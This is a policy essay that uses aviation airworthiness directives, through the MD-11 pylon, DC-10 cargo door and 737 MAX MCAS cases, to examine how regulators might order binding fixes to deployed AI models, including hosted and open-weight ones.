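# Airworthiness directives as a model for ordering fixes to deployed AI models

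## How aviation orders fixes to designs it has already approved

An airworthiness directive is a legal rule that anyone operating an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance of a particular design must follow. Regulators issue directives when they find a dangerous defect in a design that they approved, sometimes decades earlier, and that airlines still fly. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. A directive may require an inspection, a new part, a software update or a changed page in the flight manual, and very occasionally it grounds a whole fleet.

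Governments now have a comparable problem with artificial intelligence. A company tests an AI model but learns about some of its dangers only after releasing it to millions of people. Whether a regulator could order a fix to that model the way the FAA orders a fix to an airplane depends on the details of the aviation system, including the parts that work badly.

### What a type certificate approves

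A type certificate is the regulator's approval of a product's type design, meaning the drawings, specifications and limits that define the product and that every copy must match. The company that holds the certificate (the certificate holder) has duties toward the design for as long as the certificate lasts, which can be long after the last copy leaves the factory. Under section 21.51 of title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *§ 21.51*, a type certificate stays effective until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends it, revokes it or sets an end date.

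This makes sense because individual aircraft wear out, but their design doesn't. Each aircraft has its own airworthiness certificate, in which the FAA certifies that it matches its approved design and is in condition for safe operation. Under *§ 21.181 Duration* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, a standard airworthiness certificate lasts while the aircraft stays on the US register and its owner maintains it by the rules. An owner who neglects one aircraft can lose its certificate without affecting the approval of the design. Directives address flaws in the design itself, which are present in every copy. Careful maintenance to the approved standard may never remove such a flaw, because the standard includes it.

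These obligations can last for decades, as they have for the MD-11, a three-engine jet that now carries only freight. McDonnell Douglas designed it, but Boeing bought the company in 1997 and is now responsible for the design. FedEx's MD-11s are 33 years old on average, according to *FedEx bestellt Boeing 777F und 777-8F* (2026), a report on the German aviation site aero.de.

### From a defect to a binding rule

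The process usually starts with the certificate holder. Under section 21.3 of the eCFR's *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the holder must report any failure, malfunction or defect that it determines has led to one of thirteen listed occurrences. These include engine failures, fires caused by a faulty system, flammable fluid leaking near an ignition source, and significant structural failures from fatigue or corrosion. The holder must also report a defect that its quality checks missed and that could lead to one of these occurrences. The report is due within 24 hours after the holder determines that a reportable failure has occurred, and the holder need not report a failure that it attributes to bad maintenance, so reporting depends heavily on the holder's own judgment.

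The FAA then assesses the risk, sometimes by estimating how many accidents to expect across the fleet if nothing changes, as it did for the Boeing 737 MAX. A panel called the Corrective Action Review Board decides whether an unsafe condition exists and whether it needs a directive, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*. Most reports do not lead to a directive. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) gives figures from a public hearing in May 2026, where Brian Knaup, who manages the FAA branch that does this work for large airplanes, testified. Boeing sends in about 4,000 reports a year. The FAA treats about half as potential safety issues, and 50 to 100 result in directives.

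Section 39.5 of the eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* sets a two-part legal test for issuing a directive. The FAA must find that a product has an unsafe condition, and that other products of the same type design probably have it or will develop it. The second part limits directives to design or manufacturing problems across a type. If a mechanic botches a repair on one airplane, the FAA deals with that airplane by other means. Neither part depends on cost or fault, and the FAA doesn't have to know the cause of the danger before it acts.

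The certificate holder, not the regulator, designs the fix. Under section 21.99 in the eCFR, if the FAA finds that a design change is necessary, the holder must submit one for approval when the FAA asks, and must then make the technical data available to operators. The holder must also build the correction into any new copies. Often it has already published a service bulletin, a manufacturer's own instructions to inspect or modify. A bulletin is binding only if a directive or some other rule makes it so. When the FAA incorporates a bulletin into a directive, the bulletin becomes part of the law, and where the two conflict, the operator must follow the directive. Manufacturers also send out service letters, typically for informational updates.

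Operators are responsible for complying with the directive. Under section 39.7, anyone who operates a product that does not meet an applicable directive breaks the law, and under section 39.9 each flight is a new violation. The directive still applies if somebody has modified the aircraft in the affected area. If the modification interferes with the ordered work, the operator must ask the FAA to approve a different fix.

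That different fix is called an alternative method of compliance. Section 39.19 lets anyone propose one, or a different deadline, if the proposal provides an acceptable level of safety. The operator may use it only after the responsible FAA manager approves it. This is sensible because the FAA can write a specific order quickly without having to foresee every airplane it will apply to, and an operator with a better idea can propose it.

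Section 91.417 of the same title requires the owner or operator to keep records of the current status of every applicable directive, including the method of compliance and, for repeated inspections, the date the next one is due. These records go to the buyer when the aircraft is sold. Directives stay in force even after every owner has complied, because otherwise an owner could legally put the old part back. In a draft revision of its *Airworthiness Directives Manual*, the FAA tells its staff not to accept a manufacturer's assurance that the whole fleet already complies, because "the unsafe design remains approved" and nobody can be sure that a modification will stay on the aircraft.

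### Ordinary, immediate and emergency directives

A directive is a regulation, so it is subject to the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how federal agencies make rules, and people it harms can challenge it in court. Most directives go through a slow process in which the FAA publishes a proposal in the Federal Register (the government's daily journal), takes public comments, normally for at least 30 days, and then publishes a final rule with its responses to the comments.

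The FAA can adopt a rule immediately and take comments afterwards if it finds "good cause", which for safety problems means that waiting for comments would add to the risk. The draft FAA manual warns staff against artificially shortening a deadline to qualify for the exception, and against using it to clear a backlog.

The emergency directive is faster still. The FAA sends it directly to the registered owners and operators, and it takes effect when they receive it. It binds only those who receive it, so the FAA must publish the same text in the Federal Register within 30 days to bind everyone else.

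Acting quickly also limits what the FAA may order. An emergency often has a quick remedy, such as repeated inspections or a restriction on flying, and a permanent one, such as a redesigned part. The FAA has to justify skipping public comment separately for each. If the permanent remedy could wait for comments, the agency generally can't require it in the emergency order ("bootstrapping," in the manual's terms), though it may offer it as an option. So the first directive after an accident is often interim, and the permanent remedy may need a second round of rulemaking.

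### How a directive crosses borders

The European system has the same basic structure. Under rule 21.A.3A, a certificate holder must collect and analyze reports of failures and tell EASA of a possible unsafe condition within 72 hours. Rule 21.A.3B contains a two-part test very similar to the American one. It also requires the holder to propose a correction and, once EASA approves it, send the instructions to owners and operators. In the usual process, described in EASA's *What are Airworthiness Directives?*, operators report problems to the certificate holder. The holder investigates and brings EASA any problem that could recur on other aircraft, along with a suggested remedy. EASA publishes a draft for comment if there is time. If operators must act in less than 30 days, it normally issues an emergency directive without consultation.

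Aircraft of one design may be registered in many countries, so international practice divides the work between two states. The State of Design is the country with authority over the organization responsible for the design. It passes its findings to the State of Registry, the country where a given aircraft is registered, whose law binds the operator. According to *Airworthiness Directive*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, EASA automatically endorses the State of Design's directive for a foreign design unless EASA issues a different one before that directive takes effect. The FAA writes its own directive for a foreign product, usually after the foreign authority has made a safety finding.

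One authority therefore does most of the technical work on each design, and the others can rely on it. A European regulator can object to an American finding, but the American directive applies unless the regulator acts before a deadline.

### The MD-11 directives of November 2025

On November 4, 2025, a UPS MD-11 freighter taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, lost its left engine and the pylon, the structure that holds the engine to the wing. The airplane stayed airborne for 22 seconds. All three pilots and twelve people on the ground died.

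Four days later the FAA sent owners and operators an *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2025) covering the MD-11 and its freighter version, the MD-11F. On November 14 it replaced that order with a wider one. The published text of the second order, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), has eleven lettered clauses and is short enough to go through in full.

Clause (a) makes the directive effective on receipt for those who got the emergency order directly and on December 1, 2025 for everyone else. Clause (b) cancels the first directive. Clause (c) lists the airplanes covered, to which the FAA added the older DC-10 and the MD-10 (a DC-10 with a modernized cockpit) because their engine pylons are similar in design. The fleet database ch-aviation counted only seven active DC-10s in the United States, four of them firefighting tankers, and eleven related airplanes in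 storage. Clause (d) gives the filing code for engine housings and pylons.

The FAA states the unsafe condition in clause (e). An engine and pylon came off during takeoff, the same could happen again, and the result could be "loss of continued safe flight and landing". The FAA adds there that the cause is still under investigation. One accident and a judgment that other airplanes of the type probably shared the problem were enough to meet the two-part test.

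Clause (f) requires operators to comply within the times given, unless they have already done the work. Clause (g) contains the order itself. It prohibits further flight until the operator inspects the airplane and performs all applicable corrective actions "using a method approved by" a named FAA manager. The FAA did not specify what inspectors should look for or what they should do if they found it. It approved no method for the MD-11 until May 2026, so for six months the clause simply grounded the airplane. The wording was still useful because the FAA could end the grounding by approving a method, without writing a new rule.

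Clause (h) requires special approval even to fly the airplane to a repair shop, which operators are usually allowed to do. Clause (i) allows alternative methods of compliance, which the same FAA manager can approve. For repairs and modifications, a unit inside Boeing to which the FAA has delegated some of its authority can also approve them. Such delegation is routine in aviation, though a reader new to the field may find it odd that the manufacturer can approve a variation on the repair of its own defective design. The contact in clause (j) is the same Brian Knaup. Clause (k), which lists documents that the directive incorporates, reads "None", so the directive included no service bulletin for operators to follow.

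In the preamble, the FAA calls the directive an interim action, counts 167 affected airplanes on the US register, and says it has no definitive data on cost. Part 39 contains no rule on who pays. Because the operator must comply, it pays at first, minus whatever it can recover from the manufacturer under a warranty or contract. Its costs include lost flying as well as parts and labor. FedEx said the grounding could cost it up to $175 million, according to AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*.

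#### Why no directive came earlier

The emergency order came quickly, but the response before it was slow. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents but cannot issue directives, traced the failure to a steel bearing inside the pylon's rear mount. The bearing's outer ring, or race, cracked, which put uneven loads on the two metal lugs around it until both broke. Boeing had received its first report of a broken race on an MD-11 in 2002.

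The decisive moment seems to have come in 2007, when a repair shop found a broken bearing race together with a cracked lug. Boeing did put this case through its formal safety process. Its review board concluded that it was "not a safety issue", reasoning that a broken bearing would not make the joint fail and that if one lug broke, the other would hold. According to Aviation Week, an FAA adviser testified that the information that reached the agency's process did not include the lug crack, and that if it had, "the determination might very well have been different". Boeing redesigned the bearing anyway and recommended the new part to operators in a 2008 service letter, but the letter did not mention the lug crack and described existing inspections as sufficient. UPS read the letter and decided that it did not need to act.

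A second letter followed in 2011. According to the NTSB's summary, quoted by FlightGlobal, Boeing's review had found that the bearing failure "would not result in a safety of flight condition". Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, found this surprising and told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that McDonnell Douglas had described failures of the same kind of part as a "safety of flight condition" in a 1980 service bulletin. In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to let operators wait 29,260 flights, instead of 19,900, before the first advanced inspection of a group of structures that included the lugs, and the FAA agreed. The cracked lug of 2007 had come from an airplane with 6,058 flights.

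The NTSB found ten further bearing failures in service, which operators had reported inconsistently. They had told Boeing about seven and the FAA about four. They had reported only two of the ten to both, and one to neither.

Some of this evidence comes from companies with a lot of money at stake. ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew* (2026) reports that UPS, which never required the closer inspections Boeing had developed, blames Boeing for telling it the matter was not urgent. But Boeing and FAA officials conceded at the hearing that they had misunderstood the risk, so the basic story is hard to doubt. The NTSB expected to publish its final report in late 2026 or early 2027 and may well divide the blame differently.

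The directive system failed at the finding the FAA must make before it can order a fix. In 2008, the FAA had ample power to order new bearings, and the new part existed, but the agency never made that finding because the company with the best information had classified the problem as minor. Every later step, including the operators' decisions, was based on that classification.

#### Where the fleet stands now

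In May 2026, the FAA approved Boeing's procedure for returning the MD-11 to service. Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review* reports that FedEx described this as approval of Boeing's "means of compliance". Clause (g) required that approval. Each airplane needs new bearings and more frequent inspections. Kulisch's *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* reports that FedEx helped Boeing develop the new part and, on May 10, flew its first two commercial MD-11 flights since the grounding.

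UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s soon after the crash, found broken races on three, and retired the fleet before the FAA's approval came. FedEx had most of its 29 MD-11s back in service by September 30 and plans to retire them by 2032, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026); the aero.de report of December 2 puts the number in use at 24 of 28. Western Global Airlines is the only other airline that still has MD-11s. About a week before FedEx announced its order for replacements, one of its MD-11s ran off the end of a runway in Miami, and the NTSB is investigating. *Retired KC-10 Returns to Flight* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a former Air Force KC-10 tanker, one of the related models in clause (c), left storage in Arizona in October under a civilian owner.

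### The parts of an AI model that a regulator might order changed

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists mostly of numbers called weights, often many billions of them, which determine how the model turns a request into an answer. Its developer sets the weights by training, a process that automatically and repeatedly adjusts them until the model's output fits a set of examples or scores well on a set of tasks. No engineer chooses the individual values. Researchers can learn something from inspecting the weights, but they can't yet use them to predict a model's behavior the way an engineer can calculate a load from a drawing, and there is usually no single faulty part to find.

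Developers commonly change a finished model's behavior by fine-tuning it, which means training it further to change its existing weights. Because the same weights affect many behaviors, fine-tuning against one can disturb others. A developer can instead leave the weights alone and add a safety classifier, a separate, smaller model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. The developer can also roll back the model, replacing the faulty version with an earlier one.

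Who can apply any of these fixes depends on where the weights are. With a hosted model, the developer or a cloud company keeps the weights and users reach the model over a network. Whoever runs the model and serves it to users is the operator in the aviation sense, and one change on the operator's computers reaches every user of that service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, copy and alter the weights, and each person who runs a copy for others is also an operator. A corrective directive (a regulator's binding order to fix a specified hazard in a deployed AI model) would have to reach all of these operators. The FAA could send its MD-11 order to every registered owner within days of the crash, but nobody keeps a register of the people who hold copies of an open-weight model.

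## The DC-10 cargo door, where a fix was requested and not ordered

The FAA found no unsafe condition in the MD-11 before its 2025 crash, but it knew about the danger in that airplane's predecessor, the DC-10. After a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 near Windsor, Ontario, in June 1972, the FAA set aside a directive it had drafted because the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, promised to fix the doors through service bulletins. Less than 21 months later, the same type of door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 outside Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

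The FAA should have issued the directive, but a directive might not have saved the Paris flight, because the manufacturer's records listed the fix as already made on that airplane.

### How an unlocked door could look locked

The DC-10's rear cargo door opened outward, so air pressure inside the airplane pushed it outward and only the latches held it shut. An electric actuator closed four latches around rollers on the door sill. Once the actuator drove them past an "over-center" position, pressure on the door could no longer force them back. A worker then pulled down an outside handle, which slid a locking pin behind each latch, shut a small vent door and turned off a warning light in the cockpit. If the latches hadn't closed fully, the pins were supposed to block the handle, which would leave the vent door open and keep the airplane from pressurizing.

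On June 12, 1972, in Detroit, the actuator stopped early, apparently because of low voltage. According to the NTSB accident report, *American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, Near Windsor, Ontario, Canada* (1973), the ramp worker heard the motor stop and, when the handle would not close, pushed it with his knee. The handle went in, but the vent door sat slightly crooked. He showed it to a mechanic, who approved the airplane for departure. The flight engineer said the warning light never came on.

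McDonnell Douglas's tests showed that about 120 pounds of force on the handle bent the mechanism enough to stow the handle without engaging the pins. The bent parts could also touch the switch for the cockpit warning light, which needed less than an eighth of an inch of movement. So one hard push could defeat the pins, the vent door and the warning light together.

The latches were not over center, so the load on the door passed back through them to two bolts holding the actuator's bracket. McDonnell Douglas estimated that the bolts would break at a pressure difference of 4.5 pounds per square inch, and they broke at about 11,750 feet.

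When the door came off, air rushed out of the cargo compartment while the cabin above was still pressurized. This compartment, unlike others on the airplane, had no vents to the cabin, so the full pressure difference pushed down on the cabin floor, which partly collapsed. The control cables to the tail and the rear engine ran through the floor beams, and the collapse cut some and jammed others. The designers had duplicated the flight controls but routed the duplicates through the same floor.

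The crew landed in Detroit with a jammed rudder, using the two remaining engines to help control the descent and steer on the runway. Eleven of the 67 people aboard had minor injuries. The damaged floor was in a lounge where no passengers were sitting.

A cargo door had already blown off during certification tests in 1970, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*. Airlines had also sent McDonnell Douglas more than a hundred reports of difficulty closing the door, according to a documentary excerpted in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Air Safety*, a 1976 television program. Two weeks before the Windsor accident, the company issued a service bulletin recommending heavier wiring for the actuator because, it said, latch failures were delaying flights. American was not required to do the work and had not yet done it.

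### The promise that replaced the directive

NTSB's *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972), issued on July 6, asked the FAA to require two changes. The first was a locking system that physically prevented the handle and vent door from reaching their locked positions unless the pins were fully engaged. The second was vents between the cabin and the rear cargo compartment, to reduce the pressure on the floor if a door was lost.

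John Shaffer, the FAA's administrator, replied the next day. He wrote that operators were checking the doors every 100 hours and would make the changes described in two service bulletins within 300 hours. He added that the FAA was considering further changes to the door, but that complete venting might not be feasible. He did not say that the FAA would require any of this.

The FAA's later review of the Paris accident confirms that the agency had prepared an emergency directive but never released it. McDonnell Douglas proposed a company campaign to modify the fleet instead, and Shaffer agreed by telephone with the company's Jackson McGowan. Critics called it the "gentlemen's agreement". In the documentary, Shaffer defended it: "We knew what the problem was, we knew how to fix it". He recalled that every airplane was to have the fix by Friday evening. But his letter, written more than three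 weeks after the 1972 Windsor accident, gave operators another 300 hours.

Shaffer also held that a service bulletin was as effective as a directive, according to Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery*, which called this view questionable. House subcommittee records showed that several airplanes still lacked the changes eight months after the bulletin.

McDonnell Douglas gave no official explanation for opposing the directive. Time suggested that it wanted to avoid bad publicity for a new airplane. This seems plausible, because a directive would have been public and the company was competing with Boeing and Lockheed in a market that many people thought too small for all three. Officials inside the FAA also disagreed. One of them, Arvin Basnight, told a Senate hearing that he had tried to persuade others but was "vetoed", according to Reuters' *U.S.A. Worst Disaster in Aviation History Attributed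 to Inability of Airport Employee* (1974).

Shaffer's choice had some logic, since the company had the engineers and the parts, and a phone call is faster than writing a rule. If every airline had done the work properly within a week, the lack of a directive would hardly have mattered. But without one, there was no enforceable deadline and no penalty for delay. The voluntary commitments that AI companies make have the same weakness.

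#### The Applegate memorandum

Dan Applegate was director of product engineering at Convair, a General Dynamics division and DC-10 subcontractor. Two weeks after the Windsor accident, as Design News' *Designed for Disaster* recounts, he wrote to his boss that the fundamental safety of the cargo door was being progressively degraded. He thought it inevitable that DC-10 cargo doors would come open over the next 20 years, and wrote that "I would expect this to usually result in the loss of the airplane".

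Convair's management did not pass the memo on, so it could not have changed the FAA's mind. It isn't clear that today's reporting rules would make such a memo much more likely to reach the FAA, since Applegate was a subcontractor's employee making a prediction.

### The airplane with the false record

On March 3, 1974, Turkish Airlines Flight 981 took off from Orly Airport in Paris for London, carrying many passengers who had switched to it because of a strike at British Airways. At around 12,000 feet, the rear cargo door came off and the cabin floor above the compartment collapsed. The collapse threw six passengers out of the airplane, still in their seats, and left the crew with no way to regain control. The airplane crashed in the Ermenonville forest 77 seconds later. BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, attributes the different outcomes at Windsor and Paris to the load on the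 floor, which was light at Windsor and heavy at Paris, where passengers were sitting above the compartment.

The door, which investigators found in a field, lacked a support plate. McDonnell Douglas had introduced the plate in Service Bulletin 52-37, dated July 3, 1972, to stop anyone from forcing the handle shut while the latches were unlocked. This change came closest to what the NTSB wanted for the lock, but neither of the bulletins Shaffer listed in his July 7 letter included it.

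Design News reports that McDonnell Douglas finished the Turkish airplane three months after issuing the bulletins, so the company itself should have installed the plate before delivery. Its records listed the plate as installed. *Conclusions TC-JAV* (2008), which presents the French investigators' findings, reports that someone had roughly beveled the lock tube but hadn't finished the job, and nobody noticed at delivery.

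How the record came to be false remains unclear. Bruce Page, who co-wrote *Destination Disaster*, told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report in 1976 that he and his colleagues had used testimony obtained by lawyers and still couldn't get the whole truth. The FAA had not published an explanation either. Somebody may have knowingly falsified the record, or signed for work they assumed a colleague had done.

While the airplane was in service, someone also modified the door's drive mechanism in a way that did not follow another bulletin. The locking pins were out of adjustment, and so was the warning switch, which turned off the cockpit light before the door had locked. To test the effect, the French investigators borrowed a matching door from McDonnell Douglas, removed its support plate and copied the adjustments they had measured on the wreckage (*Engines and latch TC-JAV*, 2008). They could then pull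 the handle down without unusual force, even though the latches had not closed fully. The FAA's review still raises the suspicion that the worker at Orly forced the handle, but he reported no difficulty, and the French tests support his account.

After Windsor, McDonnell Douglas had added a one-inch window through which ground staff could check the pins. Nobody looked through it on the day of the accident. The worker who closed the door could not read the instructions beside it. Shaffer told reporters that the accident could have been avoided "if they closed the door properly", which is true but a weak defense. Chuck Miller, a former head of the NTSB's aviation safety bureau, argued that people were looking for an individual to blame for an error that had been designed into the system. The French investigators also found the window too small for easy inspection.

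### The directives that followed

Four days after the crash, the FAA sent DC-10 operators a telegram that made the 1972 bulletins mandatory, including the one for the support plate. Operators had to do the work before flying again and check the doors before each flight. On March 22, the agency amended the order to require a redesigned "closed loop" lock, which kept the vent door from closing unless the latches were engaged and locked. The published text, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas DC-10 Series Airplanes* (1975), gave operators until July 1, 1974 to install the lock. A later amendment also required a new warning system. Once an operator had installed that system on all its DC-10s, it could stop the special checks before each flight.

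A second order, the FAA's directive 74-12-07 (1974), required modified vent doors, replacement viewing windows and revised door markings by December 1974. The floor requirement came later, in 1975, when the FAA issued what became known as the "floors and doors" directive. It required floors that could withstand the sudden opening of a large hole in the fuselage, and it applied to the Boeing 747, the Lockheed L-1011 and the Airbus A300 as well as the DC-10.

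But the FAA did not review the cargo door designs of other airliners until 1989, when a door came off a United Airlines 747 and nine passengers died. The NTSB found that slow action by Boeing and the FAA after a similar incident in 1987 contributed to the accident.

Both houses of Congress investigated the DC-10. The Senate Commerce Committee held the hearings at which Basnight testified, and a subcommittee of the House Interstate and Foreign Commerce Committee published *Air safety, selected review of FAA performance* (1974). The MacNeil/Lehrer Report quoted Congress's finding that the FAA had shown "a sluggishness that approaches an indifference to public safety" and had left too much to McDonnell Douglas. Congress also told the agency to stop balancing passenger safety against the airlines' economic health.

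### Whether a directive would have prevented the crash

The French commission thought the missing directive mattered because, without one, the changes were not mandatory and the people concerned were not properly notified of them. It recommended using directives whenever safety could be at serious risk, "whatever the financial repercussions". This seems right for the airplanes that still lacked the changes after eight months. A directive would have grounded them if their operators missed the deadline, and foreign authorities would have learned from it that the problem was serious.

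The Turkish airplane was different because the factory's records falsely showed that it already had the support plate. The 1974 directive required the work "unless already accomplished", and a 1972 directive with the same wording would have let an airline rely on the factory's record and do nothing. The FAA's review similarly calls it unclear whether a directive would have been effective given the false records.

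The content of the order matters too. In *Safety Recommendations A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974), the NTSB told the FAA that even its first order after the Paris crash fell short of what the board had recommended in 1972, because it did not make a false lock physically impossible. The closed-loop lock did make one impossible, but McDonnell Douglas did not publish the bulletin for it until October 1973. The FAA's review describes the unreleased 1972 draft as mandating a redesign of the door's closing mechanism, so the draft may have been stricter than the bulletins that replaced it. If it had forced the company to develop the closed-loop lock a year earlier, the Paris airplane might have had one, assuming the factory actually installed it.

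Two other measures would have helped even with a false record. The check before each flight would have made a trained person responsible for looking at the pins at Orly, and venting between the cabin and the cargo compartment could have kept the floor from collapsing after the door was gone. A directive that carried out both of the NTSB's recommendations would therefore probably have saved Flight 981, but one that only made the 1972 bulletins compulsory probably would not have.

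Making a fix compulsory and verifying it are therefore separate problems. The FAA could have made the fix compulsory in 1972 by releasing its draft, but verifying it required somebody to open the door and look for the plate, because the paperwork was wrong. After the crash, the FAA began inspecting DC-10s to see whether airlines were complying. The NTSB also examined several recently modified airplanes and found that the directive itself needed fixing. The airlines had installed the window it required, but NTSB inspectors had trouble seeing the locking pins through it, even with a flashlight.

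## The Boeing 737 MAX, where an interim directive failed

In the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, Lion Air Flight 610 went down in the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive, the kind of quick, binding order it had failed to issue for the DC-10. The directive required airlines to add a procedure to the flight manual, but it didn't change the software that had pushed the airplane into its dive. On March 10, 2019, the same software forced down Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, killing 157 people.

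The FAA had the power to order more than it did. It chose a remedy that depended on pilots reacting correctly within seconds, and kept it after FAA engineers estimated that there would be about 15 more crashes without a software fix.

### How one sensor could push the nose down

The MAX is the latest version of the 737, an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing wanted the MAX to feel like the older 737 so that airlines could avoid expensive retraining. It therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small adjustable wing at the tail, to push the nose down when the angle gets too high.

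The airplane has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor read falsely high while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS pushed the nose down for up to ten seconds. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again a few seconds after they let go. On the Lion Air flight it did this more than 20 times.

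Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement. The most detailed account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation. It quotes a Boeing official who told American Airlines' pilots in November 2018 that a single fault could not make MCAS fail, because the "function and trained pilot are part of the system". One of the pilots answered that the Lion Air crew hadn't even known MCAS was on the airplane.

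### What the directive of November 2018 ordered

Boeing published a bulletin for flight crews on November 6, and the FAA issued its directive the next day, according to AIN's *Emergency AD Addresses Faulty Sensors in Boeing 737 Max* (2018). The agency already understood the failure fairly well. Its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2018-23-51* (2018) describes how one false sensor reading could cause repeated nose-down commands and "possible impact with terrain".

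Operators had three days to revise two chapters of the flight manual. Under the new text, pilots were to turn off the autopilot and hold the nose up with the control column and the electric trim switches. If the stabilizer kept moving, they were to flip two cutout switches, which disconnect its motor, and turn a wheel in the cockpit by hand. The FAA estimated the cost at one hour of work, or $85, for each of the 45 MAXs on the US register. FlightGlobal noted that the order did not mention MCAS.

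The FAA labeled the directive interim and wrote that it "might consider further rulemaking" if it identified a final action. Steve Dickson, who became the agency's administrator in 2019, later told Congress that when the FAA issued the directive, it had already decided that the permanent fix would be a change to MCAS. The directive did not order that change or set a date for it.

### The estimate of 15 more crashes

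On December 3, 2018, FAA engineers finished a calculation of how many people the flaw would kill if Boeing never fixed the software. Their method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), multiplies a chain of estimates:

expected deaths = failures per flight hour × total flight hours × chance that a failure ends in a crash × deaths per crash

Suppose, in round numbers, that a fleet of 5,000 airplanes each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, which makes 450 million flight hours. If a sensor fails in the dangerous way once every 300,000 hours, the fleet will have 1,500 such failures. If one crew in 100 then loses control, there will be 15 crashes, or one per 30 million flight hours.

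The FAA's actual estimate was 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the fleet's life, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. It assumed a fleet of 4,800 airplanes. The House committee gives the fleet's life as 30 years, while Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives it as about 45. The estimate already included the directive's expected effect, because it assumed that 99 in 100 crews would respond correctly to the failure.

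The predicted number of crashes rises in direct proportion to the share of crews assumed to fail, so assuming that ten in 100 would fail, instead of one, would have given 154 crashes. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative". He said that when he chose such a number for a different analysis, he asked several FAA pilots, got wildly different guesses and settled on 1 in 100.

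#### The thresholds

The FAA compares its results with guideline values. The guideline for the whole fleet was 0.02, according to The Columbian, so the MAX exceeded it by a factor of 770. A later draft of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* defines the unit as a "weighted event", in which a crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1 and one that kills half of them counts as 0.5. For airplanes that carry 150 people or more, the draft instead uses a guideline of three expected deaths over the fleet's remaining life.

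The draft also has a guideline for the risk to one person on board of one chance of death in 10 million per flight hour. While the manufacturer and the airlines carry out a fix, the FAA should consider urgent action if that risk exceeds one in a million per hour, and the airplane should not carry paying passengers if it exceeds one in 100,000.

For the whole fleet over the same period, the draft allows three expected deaths, or one if the purpose is to prevent a second catastrophic airline crash. The draft says these values do not "limit or compel safety action", and a review board makes the decision.

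#### Why 15 crashes did not ground the fleet

The FAA may have let the airplane fly despite predicting 15 crashes because the estimate covered 30 years and 4,800 airplanes, most of which Boeing had not yet built. That is about one crash for every 9,400 years of flying by a single airplane. The fleet had fewer than 400 airplanes at the time, and the FAA expected a fix by July 2019. On those figures, the chance of another crash before then was about 2 percent. Dickson said that the FAA ran the analysis to help decide how quickly Boeing had to fix MCAS, which fits this explanation.

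But at about 190 deaths per crash, even a 2 percent chance of a crash meant roughly four expected deaths, more than the later draft would allow when the concern is a second airline crash. The 2 percent figure also depended on the guess about pilots.

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended that guess to the House committee's staff, saying that pilots "are part of the system" and that the FAA relied on them to do certain things. An FAA representative told the Washington Examiner that such analyses often overstate the danger (*‘Clear from the beginning’*). Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's conclusions.

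Boeing had evidence against the guess. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA.

The FAA also expected the wait to be short. In November 2018 a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots that the new software would take "maybe six weeks-ish". It was due months later than that. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020) gives a deadline of April 12, 2019, while the House committee gives July. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs with the old software between the two crashes.

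### The second crash and the order of the groundings

The Ethiopian crew had the new procedure and followed part of it. When MCAS pushed the nose down after takeoff, they flipped the cutout switches. But they had left the engines at takeoff power, and by then the airplane was flying so fast that the force of the air on the stabilizer kept them from turning the trim wheel by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS moved the stabilizer again, and the airplane crashed six minutes after takeoff. A procedure that works only if the crew also controls the airplane's speed during an emergency is a weak substitute for fixing the software.

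China grounded its MAXs on March 11, the day after the crash. By March 12, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore had done so too, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Canada followed on March 13, a few hours before the United States.

The FAA delayed grounding the plane because it wanted proof that the two crashes were connected. On March 11 it told other authorities that it had no data to act on. On the evening of March 12 its acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". That day, FAA engineers completed a second risk analysis, based on the most likely explanation of the Ethiopian crash, according to an agency statement in Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*.

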